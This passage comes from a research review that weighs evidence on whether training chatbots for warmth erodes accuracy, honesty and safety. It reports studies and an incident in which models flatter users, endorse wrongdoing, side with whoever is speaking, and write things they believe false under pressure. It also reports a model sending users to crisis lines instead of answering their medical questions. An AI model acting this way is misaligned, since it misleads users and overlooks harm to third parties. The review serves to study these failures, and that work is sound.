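The warm models in the Oxford experiment gave warmer replies than the originals, but they had also been fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations. Fine-tuning can reduce a model's skill if the training material is unlike the tasks on which researchers later test it, a mismatch known as distribution shift. ShareGPT conversations run over many messages, whereas most of the tests use single questions with one right answer. Training on long conversations may therefore make a model worse at answering such questions, whatever its tone.

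To separate the effect of warmth from that of fine-tuning itself, Shi and colleagues added a control that the Oxford experiment lacked, by fine-tuning models on the same conversations with the replies unchanged. They rebuilt the Oxford training set on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions. The untoned version kept the original replies. The warm version had every reply rewritten in the Oxford style of a closest friend. The adaptive-tone version had the tone changed to suit the request. They trained three open models of about 8 billion parameters on each version: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and a relative of Qwen3-8B that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to reason. They then ran eleven tests on subjects from mathematics and medicine to honesty and empathy.

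The untoned models' scores often fell as much as the warm models' scores, and sometimes more. On GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems, DeepSeek's score fell from 82 to 55 per cent with untoned training and to 59 per cent with warm training. On TruthfulQA, Llama's score fell from 74 to 65 per cent with either kind of training. Across the thirty pairs of scores outside the empathy test, ten for each model, the warm version scored higher than the untoned one in sixteen, lower in eleven and the same in three. If warmth had caused most of the damage, the warm versions should have scored lower in most pairs.

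Warmth may still have lowered accuracy on general knowledge. On TriviaQA, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen3 each scored four points below the untoned versions, which is close to the average loss in the Oxford experiment, but the warm version of DeepSeek scored nine points higher. Answers also had to match the expected wording, so a chattier model could lose points for its phrasing.

The new control doesn't settle the dispute, because Ibrahim and colleagues at Oxford also ran one, which Shi and colleagues do not mention. The Oxford team trained models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and accuracy stayed about level or improved. If training on ShareGPT itself lowered accuracy, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

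Several differences between the studies might explain the conflict. Shi and colleagues trained each model on about five times as many conversations in total, and the harm from unsuitable material probably grows with the amount. Training on cold, concise replies may also have helped the Oxford models answer quiz questions. The untoned replies were also not rewritten, and rewriting may have improved the others in ways unrelated to tone. A fairer control would have a model rewrite every reply in a neutral style.

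### Honesty when the material fits the tests

If distribution shift causes the loss of skills, a model trained on material resembling the tests should keep its skills even when every reply is warm. Shi and colleagues tried this with 4,803 examples from ten sources, most of them similar to one of the tests. They had GPT-4o answer each request twice, once in the uniformly warm style and once with adaptive tone.

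Most of the damage disappeared. The warm version of DeepSeek matched the original on GSM8K and TriviaQA, and the warm Llama lost one point on GSM8K and none on TruthfulQA. But this is weaker support than it looks, because the new training set was less than a third the size of the old one, which gave training less opportunity to erode the models' existing knowledge, and several of its sources were practice questions for the same tests. The models also gained less warmth. On CounselBench, where GPT-4o rates the empathy of replies to counselling questions from 1 to 5, Llama's score rose by 0.14, compared with 0.81 after warm training on ShareGPT, and Qwen3's score fell.

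Honesty was the large exception. The MASK items in this study ask for disinformation, such as a persuasive article arguing that the 1969 moon landing was a hoax. The researchers separately establish what the model believes, then check whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. A low score suggests that the model often wrote things it believed were false. The table shows the percentage of honest results.

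| Model | Original | ShareGPT, untoned | ShareGPT, warm | ShareGPT, adaptive | Matched, warm | Matched, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50 | 34 | 42 | 70 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen3 | 31 | 63 | 65 | 68 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek | 68 | 42 | 57 | 72 | 55 | 62 |

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* found that uniformly warm training on matched material made all three models less honest, which seems to contradict its title. Llama's score fell from 50 to 27 per cent and DeepSeek's from 68 to 55. One possible defence is that none of the ten sources consisted of requests for disinformation, so the material did not really match this test. The matched set also had no untoned version, so fine-tuning in general could have caused the fall from the original scores.

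Neither reply explains the gap between the last two columns. The warm and adaptive versions learned from answers to the same requests, and only the tone instructions differed, yet the adaptive version was more honest in all three models. The same was true after ShareGPT training. The test has only 125 items, so some of these gaps could be chance, but all six favour the adaptive version. Even with adaptive tone, Llama and DeepSeek still scored below their original versions when trained on the matched material.

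In the ShareGPT columns, the warm models were more honest than the untoned ones, slightly in some cases and clearly in others, so a warm tone did not lower honesty by itself. The warm models did worse only than models whose training included some firm replies. This fits the idea that models need practice at firmness, and that rewriting every training example in the voice of a supportive friend takes that practice away.

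#### Sad users again

Sadness did the most damage in the Oxford experiment, but unfortunately nobody has tested the untoned models on sad messages. Shi and colleagues did test the original Llama and DeepSeek and their versions with matched training. They added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after ordinary questions and called the result EmoFact.

On medical reasoning, a sad sentence from the user lowered the original Llama's score by 14 points and the warm version's by 5. The original DeepSeek's score fell by 9 points and the warm version's by 4. The warm models' scores may have fallen less because their training included medical questions. On many of the other tests, emotion raised or lowered scores by only a few points.

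The original Llama sometimes responded to an emotional medical question by directing the user to crisis support instead of answering. It had received no extra warmth training, so even without such training a model can respond to a user's distress and neglect the rest of the message. In the father's case, the equivalent would be a reply that gave his daughter a helpline number for her exhaustion but didn't mention the door.

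### Safe replies and who they protect

Of the measures in this study, BeaverTails comes closest to measuring harm. Shi and colleagues sent each model 700 BeaverTails prompts and had GPT-4o mark every reply as safe or unsafe, checking for fourteen kinds of harm. The table shows the percentage of safe replies.

| Model | Original | ShareGPT, untoned | ShareGPT, warm | ShareGPT, adaptive | Matched, warm | Matched, adaptive |
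|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 81 | 84 | 79 | 87 | 87 | 89 |
| Qwen3 | 93 | 87 | 89 | 87 | 89 | 85 |
| DeepSeek | 90 | 89 | 86 | 92 | 89 | 87 |

Warmth had no consistent effect. Compared with training on ShareGPT without an added tone, warm training lowered the rate of safe replies by five percentage points in Llama and three in DeepSeek, and raised it by two in Qwen3. With 700 prompts, differences of three or four points can arise by chance. Adaptive tone clearly outperformed uniform warmth in two models after ShareGPT training, but that advantage mostly disappeared with matched material, and it reversed for Qwen3 and DeepSeek.

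Much of the test covers harms that usually fall on people other than the user, such as violence, child abuse, hate speech, invasion of privacy, property crime and terrorism. Other harms in the test, such as self-harm, mainly threaten the user. Shi and colleagues give one overall rate for each model, so the scores do not show whether warmth affected responses to the two kinds of harm differently.

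More importantly, GPT-4o judged only whether the reply itself was harmful, so a reply could pass without mentioning who might get hurt. If the daughter's assistant told her to be gentle with herself and said nothing about the door, the reply would probably count as safe because it would contain no violence, abuse or dangerous instructions. BeaverTails can therefore show that a warm model doesn't give harmful replies, but not that it warns users when someone is in danger.

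### Does adaptive tone teach both at once?

Adaptive tone trains a model to choose between kindness and firmness depending on the message, rather than to combine them in the same reply. In the ShareGPT version, factual and technical questions received direct replies, mistaken claims received firm ones, and emotional or personal messages received warm ones. Refusals and replies about medicine, law or safety used a professional tone.

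The daughter's message is personal and emotional and asks for support, so the obvious label is "warm". Adaptive training would then give her much the same reply as uniform warmth. Her message also concerns safety, which calls for the professional tone, but she might stop reading a reply in that tone before she reached the part about fire. Shi and colleagues assigned the tone in the matched set by source, not by message, and they acknowledge that real messages often mix emotional needs with factual and safety-related ones.

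After adaptive training on ShareGPT, all three models also scored lower for empathy on CounselBench than their originals, while the uniformly warm models scored higher. DeepSeek scored 4.49 with warm training and 3.32 with adaptive training. With matched material, the two styles scored about the same. The gains in honesty on ShareGPT therefore came from models that had become less comforting, which is a drawback for developers who want a warm assistant.

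A system prompt by Shi and colleagues, called "guardrailed warmth", came closer to achieving both. It told the model to acknowledge feelings in a sentence or two and then help, and never to agree with incorrect claims just to be supportive. Compared with a plain prompt that banned emotional language, it raised GPT-4o-mini's honesty on MASK from 12 to 58 per cent, its safe replies from 77 to 87 per cent and its empathy from 3.67 to 3.79. In Llama, honesty rose from 50 to 76 per cent, safe replies from 81 to 85 per cent and empathy from 3.47 to 3.77. The gains in empathy are small, but all three measures improved in both models. Sycophancy barely changed. When a user had stated an opinion on politics, philosophy or research, GPT-4o-mini still chose the matching answer 90 per cent of the time, and Llama 85 per cent.

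Cheung and Yang came closest to training warmth and firmness in the same reply. They rewrote the users' messages in their training data to sound disagreeable, and paired them with warm replies that calmed the situation without giving in. In four small models, this reduced harmful answers compared with ordinary warm rewriting, while preserving the models' warmth. When they changed only the users' messages, the models became safer but no warmer. However, the daughter isn't hostile, and training a model to stay calm with angry users may not teach it to tell a sad user something alarming.

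#### Rewarding empathy directly

Commercial developers also use preference training, for which the evidence is thinner. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 emotional messages and had another model score its replies. Most of the reward depended on whether the model understood the user's point of view, how warmly it expressed itself, and whether it met the user's unspoken need. Smaller parts covered length and general quality, including objectivity and accuracy. No part of the reward concerned the people the user mentioned.

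The model's empathy score on CounselBench rose from 3.59 to 3.92. Its honesty on MASK fell from 26 to 20 per cent and its score on TriviaQA from 35 to 29 per cent, while safe replies stayed at 92 per cent. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a single training run on one model, without a control that received a different reward. In this run, a small reward for accuracy, judged by a model with no reference answer to check against, did not prevent the declines in honesty and accuracy.

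#### What is left of the charge against warmth

These experiments make it hard to argue that warmth accounts for all the damage in warm models, since fine-tuning on the same conversations without the warmth did similar damage. The remaining objection is to uniform warmth, which developers could correct. A model that learns to be a supportive friend in every reply becomes less willing to stand by what it knows than one that also learns to be firm.

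The Oxford team might accept much of this. In PsyPost's *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic makes them less factually accurate*, Ibrahim rejects both the conclusion that "warmth is bad" and the advice to ask for colder chatbots. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the loss comes from tone and how much from the training material. Experiments on 8-billion-parameter models cannot show this for the far larger models most people use.

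### Kind and firm over ten turns

Pulipaka and colleagues used longer conversations, which give a model more opportunity than a quiz question to be kind and firm at once. A model played the user for five messages, and the assistant replied to each. The simulated user followed a plan for applying pressure, such as repeating a request or expressing distress, but adapted to what the assistant wrote. Of the 500 scenarios, 390 tested for sycophancy. The other 110 tested whether the assistant acknowledged what users had shared about their feelings, efforts and limits, without distorting it or overriding their choices.

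A judging model scored every conversation on both counts, from 1 (pass) to 4 (severe failure). The two scores are separate so that sympathy does not count as sycophancy, as it can in an earlier benchmark called ELEPHANT. The judge agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with one another.

#### The colleague who missed a deadline

Pulipaka and colleagues explain their scoring rules with the example of a team leader whose colleague has missed a deadline. The leader is frustrated, suspects without evidence that the colleague did it on purpose, and asks for help with a complaint. A good reply acknowledges the frustration and drafts a complaint about the delay and its effects. A sycophantic reply calls the colleague malicious or drafts a demand for the colleague's dismissal.

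It is easy to imagine an assistant slipping from comforting the leader to condemning someone else. "That must be so frustrating" validates the leader's feelings. "You don't deserve to be sabotaged like that" sounds similar, but it accuses someone who isn't there to answer and who could lose a job over it. Here the assistant creates the danger to a third party. The daughter's assistant would instead fail by leaving a danger out, but both failures begin with trying to make the user feel better.

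A reply can be warm without accusing the other people involved. In a side experiment, Pulipaka and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna write fifty pairs of replies with the same sympathetic opening and opposite conclusions. In one pair, the parents of a newborn had banned the grandparents from holding the baby because they refused flu shots, but favoured relatives who had at least tried to get vaccinated. Both replies recognised how stressful it is to protect a newborn in flu season. The fair reply then recommended a single rule for everybody and masked visits for the grandparents, while the flattering one called the grandparents selfish. The judge passed all fifty fair replies and failed 48 of the flattering ones.

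#### Three prompts

The main experiment tested eight recent models under different system prompts. The baseline prompt specified a warm, witty "AI friend" who validates feelings but avoids flattery. The accuracy-first prompt specified a neutral tone and conclusions that went no further than the evidence. For four of the models, the researchers also tried a combined prompt that kept most of the accuracy rules but added moderate warmth. It included an instruction to recognise how events had affected the user without automatically accepting the user's account of other people's motives. The table gives the percentage of conversations that failed.

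| Model | Sycophancy: baseline | Sycophancy: accuracy-first | Sycophancy: combined | Feelings: baseline | Feelings: accuracy-first | Feelings: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4 | 7.4 | 24.9 | 5.5 | 41.8 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.7 | 22.3 | not tested | 4.5 | 9.1 | not tested |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1 | 16.2 | 28.2 | 5.5 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 53.8 | 7.2 | not tested | 0.9 | 25.5 | not tested |
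| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2 | 7.3 | not tested | 1.8 | 12.8 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3 | 7.4 | 18.7 | 5.5 | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 15.5 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2 | 0.8 | not tested | 26.4 | 40.0 | not tested |

With the friendly baseline prompt, models were often sycophantic but, apart from Grok, rarely cold. The accuracy-first prompt greatly reduced sycophancy in all eight models. It also made all eight mishandle feelings more often, and for five the increase was statistically significant. About half of these new failures were severe.

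Coldness can hurt third parties too. In one conversation under the accuracy-first prompt, GPT-6-Astra wrote five replies about crash data without acknowledging that the user's brother was in intensive care. The judge counted this as a failure to respond to the user, but the replies also ignored the brother. A developer who removed warmth to protect people like the father could end up with an assistant that ignores them because it is cold instead.

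The accuracy-first prompt's effect did not depend on its exact wording. On a subset of 200 scenarios with four of the models, a prompt of only sixty words had a similar effect on three. A longer one that explicitly allowed warmth still made Gemini and GPT-5.6-Sol colder, with failures on feelings rising from 6 to 32 per cent for Gemini and from 1 to 16 per cent for GPT-5.6-Sol.

The combined prompt did better, cutting sycophancy by roughly half or more in all four models, and no model mishandled feelings in more than 2 of the 110 conversations. Accuracy-first still produced the least sycophancy, so some of the trade-off remained. The result also overstates how well the prompt works, because Pulipaka and colleagues tuned it by hand against their own scoring rules. They present it as a sign of what careful prompting can achieve on this test, not as a remedy that would work elsewhere. A tougher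 simulated user might also have exposed more coldness. When GPT-6-Astra played the user in a separate check, the three assistants tested mishandled feelings far more often.

#### Where the combined prompt fell short

The combined prompt worked least well in the conversations most like the daughter's, the 110 scenarios about feelings. The judge also scored these for sycophancy, and the prompt made little difference to three of the four models. DeepSeek's failure rate fell from 37.3 to 34.5 per cent and GLM's from 50.0 to 47.3, while GPT-6-Astra's stayed at 14.5. Only Gemini improved much, from 65.5 to 47.3 per cent. The accuracy-first prompt lowered the rate in all four, so the models could be firmer in these conversations, but they seldom managed it while also attending closely to the user's feelings.

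Higher stakes did not make the models firmer either. The scenarios had three levels of severity, from trivial matters to serious or irreversible consequences. Under the baseline prompt, the average rate of sycophancy was 46.5 per cent at the lowest level and 48.6 per cent at the highest. The simulated users also pressed harder in the serious scenarios, which may have cancelled out any extra caution.

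The subject of the conversation made a bigger difference. Conversations about family, friends and social life had the most failures on both counts. Under the baseline prompt, 57 per cent of them showed sycophancy, compared with 30 per cent of those about science and technology. The figure was 56 per cent for both intimate relationships and work. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that pressure may work best where the evidence consists of feelings and loyalties, while technical subjects give a model facts to rely on. Family conversations also often involve people who are not there to give their side.

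In one of their examples, a user who had argued with a relative called Dave drafted a message to the family's group chat about sharing the work and costs of caring for an elderly mother. Claude Fable 5.1 first warned that Dave would read the message as a continuation of the argument. The user changed a few words, then demanded a yes or no on whether the draft was fair to Dave, and Claude said yes. It then argued that Dave would feel ambushed if the user sent the message on the morning of the family meeting. The user replied that the shock was intentional, and Claude found "a real logic" in that too.

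## The case that the fault lies in taking the user's side

An assistant could also fail the father in a flat, businesslike tone. "Locking the door is a reasonable precaution, given your working hours and budget" offers no sympathy, yet it endorses the lock as fully as a warm reply could. On the view that the fault lies in taking the user's side, tone is incidental. People rate replies highly when the replies tell them they are right, so models learn to write such replies, and a reply that assumes the daughter is right is unlikely to ask about the father.

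Most of the evidence comes from two papers led by Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford University. They measure how often models side with users, mostly in everyday quarrels rather than situations where somebody could be seriously hurt. One study varied the tone of finished replies, but neither trained a model for warmth, so both are indirect evidence about the father's case.

### Eleven models and three sets of messages

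Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested eleven models for social sycophancy, which is sycophancy about users' own actions, motives and side of a conflict. Four were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were models that anyone can download. The researchers measured the endorsement rate, which is the share of replies that approved of what the user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that took an explicit position on it.

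The first set of messages consisted of requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. Another set came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose readers had said the poster was in the wrong. The last set consisted of single sentences, taken from an advice forum, in which people mentioned doing or planning something harmful, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

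| Messages | Number | People's endorsement rate | Models' average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Posters whom readers judged in the wrong | 2,000 | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| Problematic actions | 6,560 | not measured | 47% |

The paper's best-known figure is that models endorsed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This appears to be a difference in percentage points, the average of 48, 51 and 47. On requests for advice, people's rate was 39 per cent and the models' was 87, which is 48 points higher and more than double. A rate 49 per cent higher than people's would be only about 58 per cent. The average also treats people's rate as zero for the problematic actions, where nobody measured it.

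#### The replies that took no position

These rates leave out most replies, because they count only those that openly approved or openly disapproved. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the preprint of the study, that they set aside 77 per cent of the replies about problematic actions for this reason. Of all the replies about these actions, about 10 per cent openly approved and about 12 per cent openly disapproved. When all replies to requests for advice are counted, models openly approved in 25 per cent and people in 12 per cent. Models were still twice as approving, but the gap was 13 points rather than 48.

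The researchers had a good reason for setting these replies aside. Human annotators agreed on only 49 per cent of cases when distinguishing tacit approval from neutrality, but on 84 per cent when distinguishing only open approval from open disapproval. But the excluded replies are the ones that matter most for the father, because a reply that comforted his daughter, suggested a weekly schedule and never mentioned the door would probably be among them.

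#### Who the actions would hurt

The preprint's categories allow a rough count of the problematic actions by victim, though the study does not sort them that way. About 3,200 of the 6,526 statements in the breakdown, or 49 per cent, describe things that mainly hurt other people, such as damage to a relationship, rudeness, deception, invasion of privacy and violence. About 1,760 more, or 27 per cent, describe things that mainly threaten the user, through self-harm, health risks, addiction or debt. The rest, which include irresponsible and illegal behaviour, could hurt either.

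Few of the actions that hurt others involve physical danger. Only 221 statements are classed as violence, including one from a user who tried to punch an older sister and missed. The researchers give each model a single endorsement rate across all categories, so a model could approve of most rudeness and hardly any violence and still score 47 per cent. The rates also varied widely, with DeepSeek's model endorsing 71 per cent of the actions on which it took a position, GPT-4o 67 per cent, Claude 29 per cent and Qwen's model 22 per cent.

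#### Verdicts without any tone

The Reddit test supports the view that tone is incidental, since the models evidently did not need a warm style to endorse a poster. The researchers told them to output only "YTA" or "NTA", the forum's abbreviations for "you're the asshole" and "not the asshole", which left no room for sympathy. The models still sided with the poster half the time, only slightly less than the 56 per cent when they wrote full replies. However, all 11 models were finished products whose makers had already shaped how they treat users, so training for warmth could still have contributed to the verdicts.

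### What approval does to the person who gets it

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel from the Reddit forum. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done, then wrote a message to the other person. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. A system prompt told the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

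The table shows how much higher or lower participants scored after approval than after disapproval, on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, supposed author varied | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants who received an approving reply felt 25 to 62 per cent more in the right than those who received a disapproving one, and were 10 to 28 per cent less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. In their messages to the other person, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50 per cent after approval. Participants trusted a reply more when they believed a human had written it, but it influenced their judgement no more than when they believed the same reply came from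 an AI.

Participants also rated approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. In the live chats and the experiment on tone, they trusted the approving model 6 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. Many called it objective or fair.

The effects were smallest in the live chats, the most realistic of the three. No group received a neutral reply, so the effects also reflect the difference between approval and condemnation. The researchers had chosen ambiguous conflicts for the live chats, so a model that called the user's behaviour morally unacceptable was often being unfair to the user. Part of the gap may come from people who felt guilty after an undeserved scolding. The researchers did try neutral replies, but found that people often took them as approval. The daughter might also take a reply that left out the lock as approval.

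### The same verdict in two voices

The experiment on tone, which had 804 participants, separated how a reply sounded from whose side it took. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound more intimate, personal and casual, like a close friend, without changing its content. Each quarrel then had four replies, because the approving and disapproving replies each came in a friendly and a machine-like version.

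In one of the quarrels, the user had announced a pregnancy to relatives at Christmas in the home of a sister-in-law who had miscarried three weeks earlier. The machine-like, approving reply said the user had been as cautious as possible and should not feel guilty. The friendly, disapproving reply began with "Hey there", said a friend would be honest, and told the user the timing had been insensitive.

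Tone had no statistically significant effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict, and it did not change the effect of approval on either. In the preprint's analysis, approval raised the sense of being right by about 2 points, while friendliness raised it by 0.15, with a margin of error that included zero. Tone did affect participants' moral trust in the model, which approval raised by less when the reply was friendly.

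Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing a model's style is unlikely to solve the problem. That follows if the reply already endorses the user's side, since a cooler tone would leave its effect on the reader about the same. But warmth training could still be harmful. Cheng and colleagues fixed each reply's verdict before changing its tone, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues changed the tone through training and found that the content got worse. Both results can hold, in which case warmth training would be one cause of the endorsement that does the damage.

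### The other person drops out

The result most relevant to the father comes from the live chats. The researchers checked whether each reply mentioned anyone besides the user and whether it considered how that person might see the situation. The approving model mentioned other people significantly less often. It considered their perspective in fewer than 10 per cent of its replies, much less often than the disapproving model.

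Both versions were given the same instructions to be polite, respectful and empathic and to acknowledge the user's feelings where appropriate. They differed in whose side they took, so greater sympathy for the user cannot easily explain the narrowing here, unlike in Batson's study, where participants favoured Sheri Summers after imagining her feelings. An assistant could apparently lose sight of a third party just by arguing the user's case.

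This evidence has limits. A model told to condemn somebody has to explain whom they hurt, so the disapproving model may have mentioned the other person unusually often. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they produced the bias with a prompt rather than training. They also steered the chats towards fairly minor conflicts and away from clear-cut wrongs such as physical abuse. The absent person was typically a sibling who had not been invited to a party or a partner upset about an ex. Leaving out a sibling's hurt feelings is less serious than leaving out a fire risk, and a model might well do one without the other.

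### Both sides of one quarrel

Cheng's other paper offers a stricter way to detect side-taking. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, start from the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the self-image a person wants to preserve in front of others. They define social sycophancy as protecting the user's face too much, and measure four forms of it:

- **Validation:** the reply affirms the user's emotions or perspective.
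- **Indirectness:** it hedges where clear guidance was possible.
- **Framing:** it accepts the user's description of the situation without questioning it.
- **Moral sycophancy:** it sides with the user in a conflict, whichever side the user is on.

For the first three measures, a model's score is the rate among its replies minus the rate among people's replies to the same messages. On requests for advice, the 11 models validated the user in 72 per cent of replies and people did so in 22 per cent, which gives an average score of 0.50. The models were indirect in 84 per cent of replies, compared with 21 per cent for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for people.

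#### Is it sycophantic to acknowledge feelings?

The obvious objection is that the validation measure treats any acknowledgement of feelings as sycophancy. In one of ELEPHANT's examples, a married woman with a baby asks how to be more confident when making friends. The reply counted as sycophantic tells her that her feelings are completely normal, which is kind and probably true. The warm, alert reply to the daughter would also score as sycophantic for saying "you sound exhausted", even though it then warns her about a fire.

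*ELEPHANT* concedes that validation can be appropriate in some contexts. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, note that some of *ELEPHANT*'s measures may count ordinary empathy and politeness, and FIGS scores the treatment of feelings separately for this reason. The human baseline is also a problem. Reddit commenters, who wrote most of the human replies, have a reputation for being blunt, and a nurse or a good friend would surely validate more than 22 per cent of the time. The validation score therefore shows that models are more soothing than Reddit commenters, but not that they have worse judgement.

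#### The paired test

The test for moral sycophancy avoids this objection. The researchers took 1,591 quarrels in which Reddit readers had sided with the poster, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other person's point of view. They then asked each model for a verdict, without explanation, on both versions. The score is the share of quarrels in which the model tells both parties they are not in the wrong. A model that does this is siding with whoever is speaking, whatever its moral standards.

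In one pair, a mother and daughter argued about birth control, and the mother called the daughter young and stupid. Gemini took the daughter's side no matter which of them asked. GPT-4o told each of them she was not in the wrong.

On average, models cleared both parties in 48 per cent of quarrels. The rate was 15 per cent for Claude and Gemini, 22 for GPT-5, 40 for GPT-4o and 68 for the smallest Llama model. Tossing a coin for each verdict would clear both parties 25 per cent of the time, so the average is well above chance, though Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 are below it.

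A model may clear both parties for reasons other than taking the user's side. GPT-4o may have made the wrongdoer's version too sympathetic, and in some quarrels nobody is at fault, though the test allowed only two verdicts. In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers rewrote the stories in the third person, so that they were no longer about the user. Validation fell, but the share of quarrels in which models cleared both parties barely changed, going from 40 to 35 per cent for GPT-4o and from 67 to 68 per cent for Llama-70B. These models may be accepting the story as told, whoever it is about. That would be bad for the father too, because the assistant has only his daughter's story, and he hardly appears in it.

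#### Newer models and ordinary apps

The models in both of Cheng's papers date from 2025 or earlier. Klem and Peters repeated parts of ELEPHANT on newer models (ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash). They tested each model both through its API, which software developers use, and through its public app or website. Almost all earlier research on sycophancy had relied on APIs.

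Averaged over the four measures, social sycophancy was more common in the public version than through the API for three of the four models. ChatGPT's rate was 82 per cent in the public version and 64 per cent through the API, and Claude's was 64 and 45 per cent. DeepSeek was the exception, at 43 per cent in the public version and 82 per cent through the API. In the paired test, the public version of ChatGPT cleared both parties 24 percentage points more often than the API version.

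These results complicate the claim that tone is incidental. Companies add instructions to the public versions of their models, often to make them sound supportive, and Klem and Peters suggest that these instructions may make the models more sycophantic as well as warmer. They could not test this, because the public versions may also differ in other ways, such as safety filters and how messages are routed between models. If they are right, instructions to sound supportive affect a model's verdicts even when its reply is only three letters long.

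### How models learn to take sides

If people reward endorsement, it should show up in preference data, the pairs of replies, one marked as better, that developers use to train models. *ELEPHANT* compared the preferred and rejected replies to 1,445 requests for advice from three such datasets. Among the preferred replies, 38 per cent validated the user and 58 per cent were indirect, compared with 33 and 54 per cent of the rejected ones. In 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset meant to make models helpful and harmless, the differences were one percentage point for validation and six for indirectness.

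These differences are statistically significant but small, although training on many thousands of pairs could magnify them. They are in validation and indirectness, which are largely matters of manner rather than of taking the user's side. The preferred and rejected replies did not differ significantly in either comparison on framing, which is closer to side-taking, and the researchers did not measure moral sycophancy in the preference data. On their own, these figures suggest that raters reward a gentle manner, which supports the case against warmth at least as well as the case against side-taking. The experiments provide better evidence that people reward endorsement, because participants gave higher marks to replies that approved of them.

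Preference training can also make a model less validating. ELEPHANT trained Llama-8B to prefer validating replies only where people had validated the user, and its validation score on requests for advice fell from 0.59 to −0.12, slightly below the human level. The same method did not reduce the model's acceptance of the user's framing (0.30 before training, 0.32 after), which matters more than validation in the father's case.

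#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when users' approval gets more weight in training. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted to improve the model's default personality and make it feel more intuitive and effective. *Expanding on sycophancy*, the fuller account OpenAI published in May, describes the update of 25 April as a combination of changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change was an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

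Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Anger is usually directed at someone, so other people were presumably at risk too, although the dangers OpenAI listed (mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour) mostly concern users.

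OpenAI's checks did not stop the launch. It had asked its testers to look at tone and style but had given them no explicit instructions about sycophancy, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Some testers said the model felt slightly "off", but people liked it in trials with a small share of users, and OpenAI went ahead. After complaints, it restored an earlier version, which took about 24 hours, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and make personal advice a larger part of its safety work.

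The episode fits the view that models learn to take the user's side because users reward it. But it does not show whether feedback or warmth was responsible, because OpenAI was adjusting both the model's personality and its use of feedback in the same update. Sycophancy in GPT-4o also predates the thumbs-up signal. The November 2024 version, from five months before the update, told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 40 per cent of quarrels.

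## What clinical training teaches about empathy and danger to others

Like the assistant, a social worker visiting the daughter at home would need to be kind to her, because she is exhausted, and to protect her father, who is alone behind a locked door. Therapists and social workers have faced both demands for decades, and they disagree about whether sympathy for the person in front of them makes it harder to protect someone else.

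Research on human professionals is only indirect evidence about AI assistants, but some of it measures things that research on models has not. Donald Forrester, a British social work researcher, and his colleagues scored how much empathy social workers showed and, separately, whether they brought up the danger to a child.

### Accepting a person without approving of the act

Therapists' emphasis on empathy owes much to the American psychologist Carl Rogers, who argued in the 1950s that people change when a therapist understands their experience from their point of view and accepts them without conditions. Accepting a person in this sense does not require approving of what they do, so a counsellor could accept the daughter completely and still think the lock was dangerous. Rogers also wanted therapists to be genuine, which is hard to reconcile with hiding a serious worry behind a kind manner.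 But his method lets the client lead, and a counsellor who followed it strictly might wait for the daughter to mention the risk of fire herself.

Marsha Linehan, who developed dialectical behaviour therapy, gave therapists the more specific rule that they should validate only what is valid. The daughter's exhaustion and her need to keep her job are valid, but the idea that a locked door keeps her father safe is not. This rule is close to the distinction between validation and endorsement, but it also requires the therapist to work out which parts of the message are sound before responding to any of them. The Oxford team's instructions for warm rewriting included validating feelings but not this step.

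Linehan's rule covers how therapists should respond to a bad idea once they have recognised it, so it doesn't help them recognise that a man with dementia could be trapped in a fire.

### Social workers and an actor

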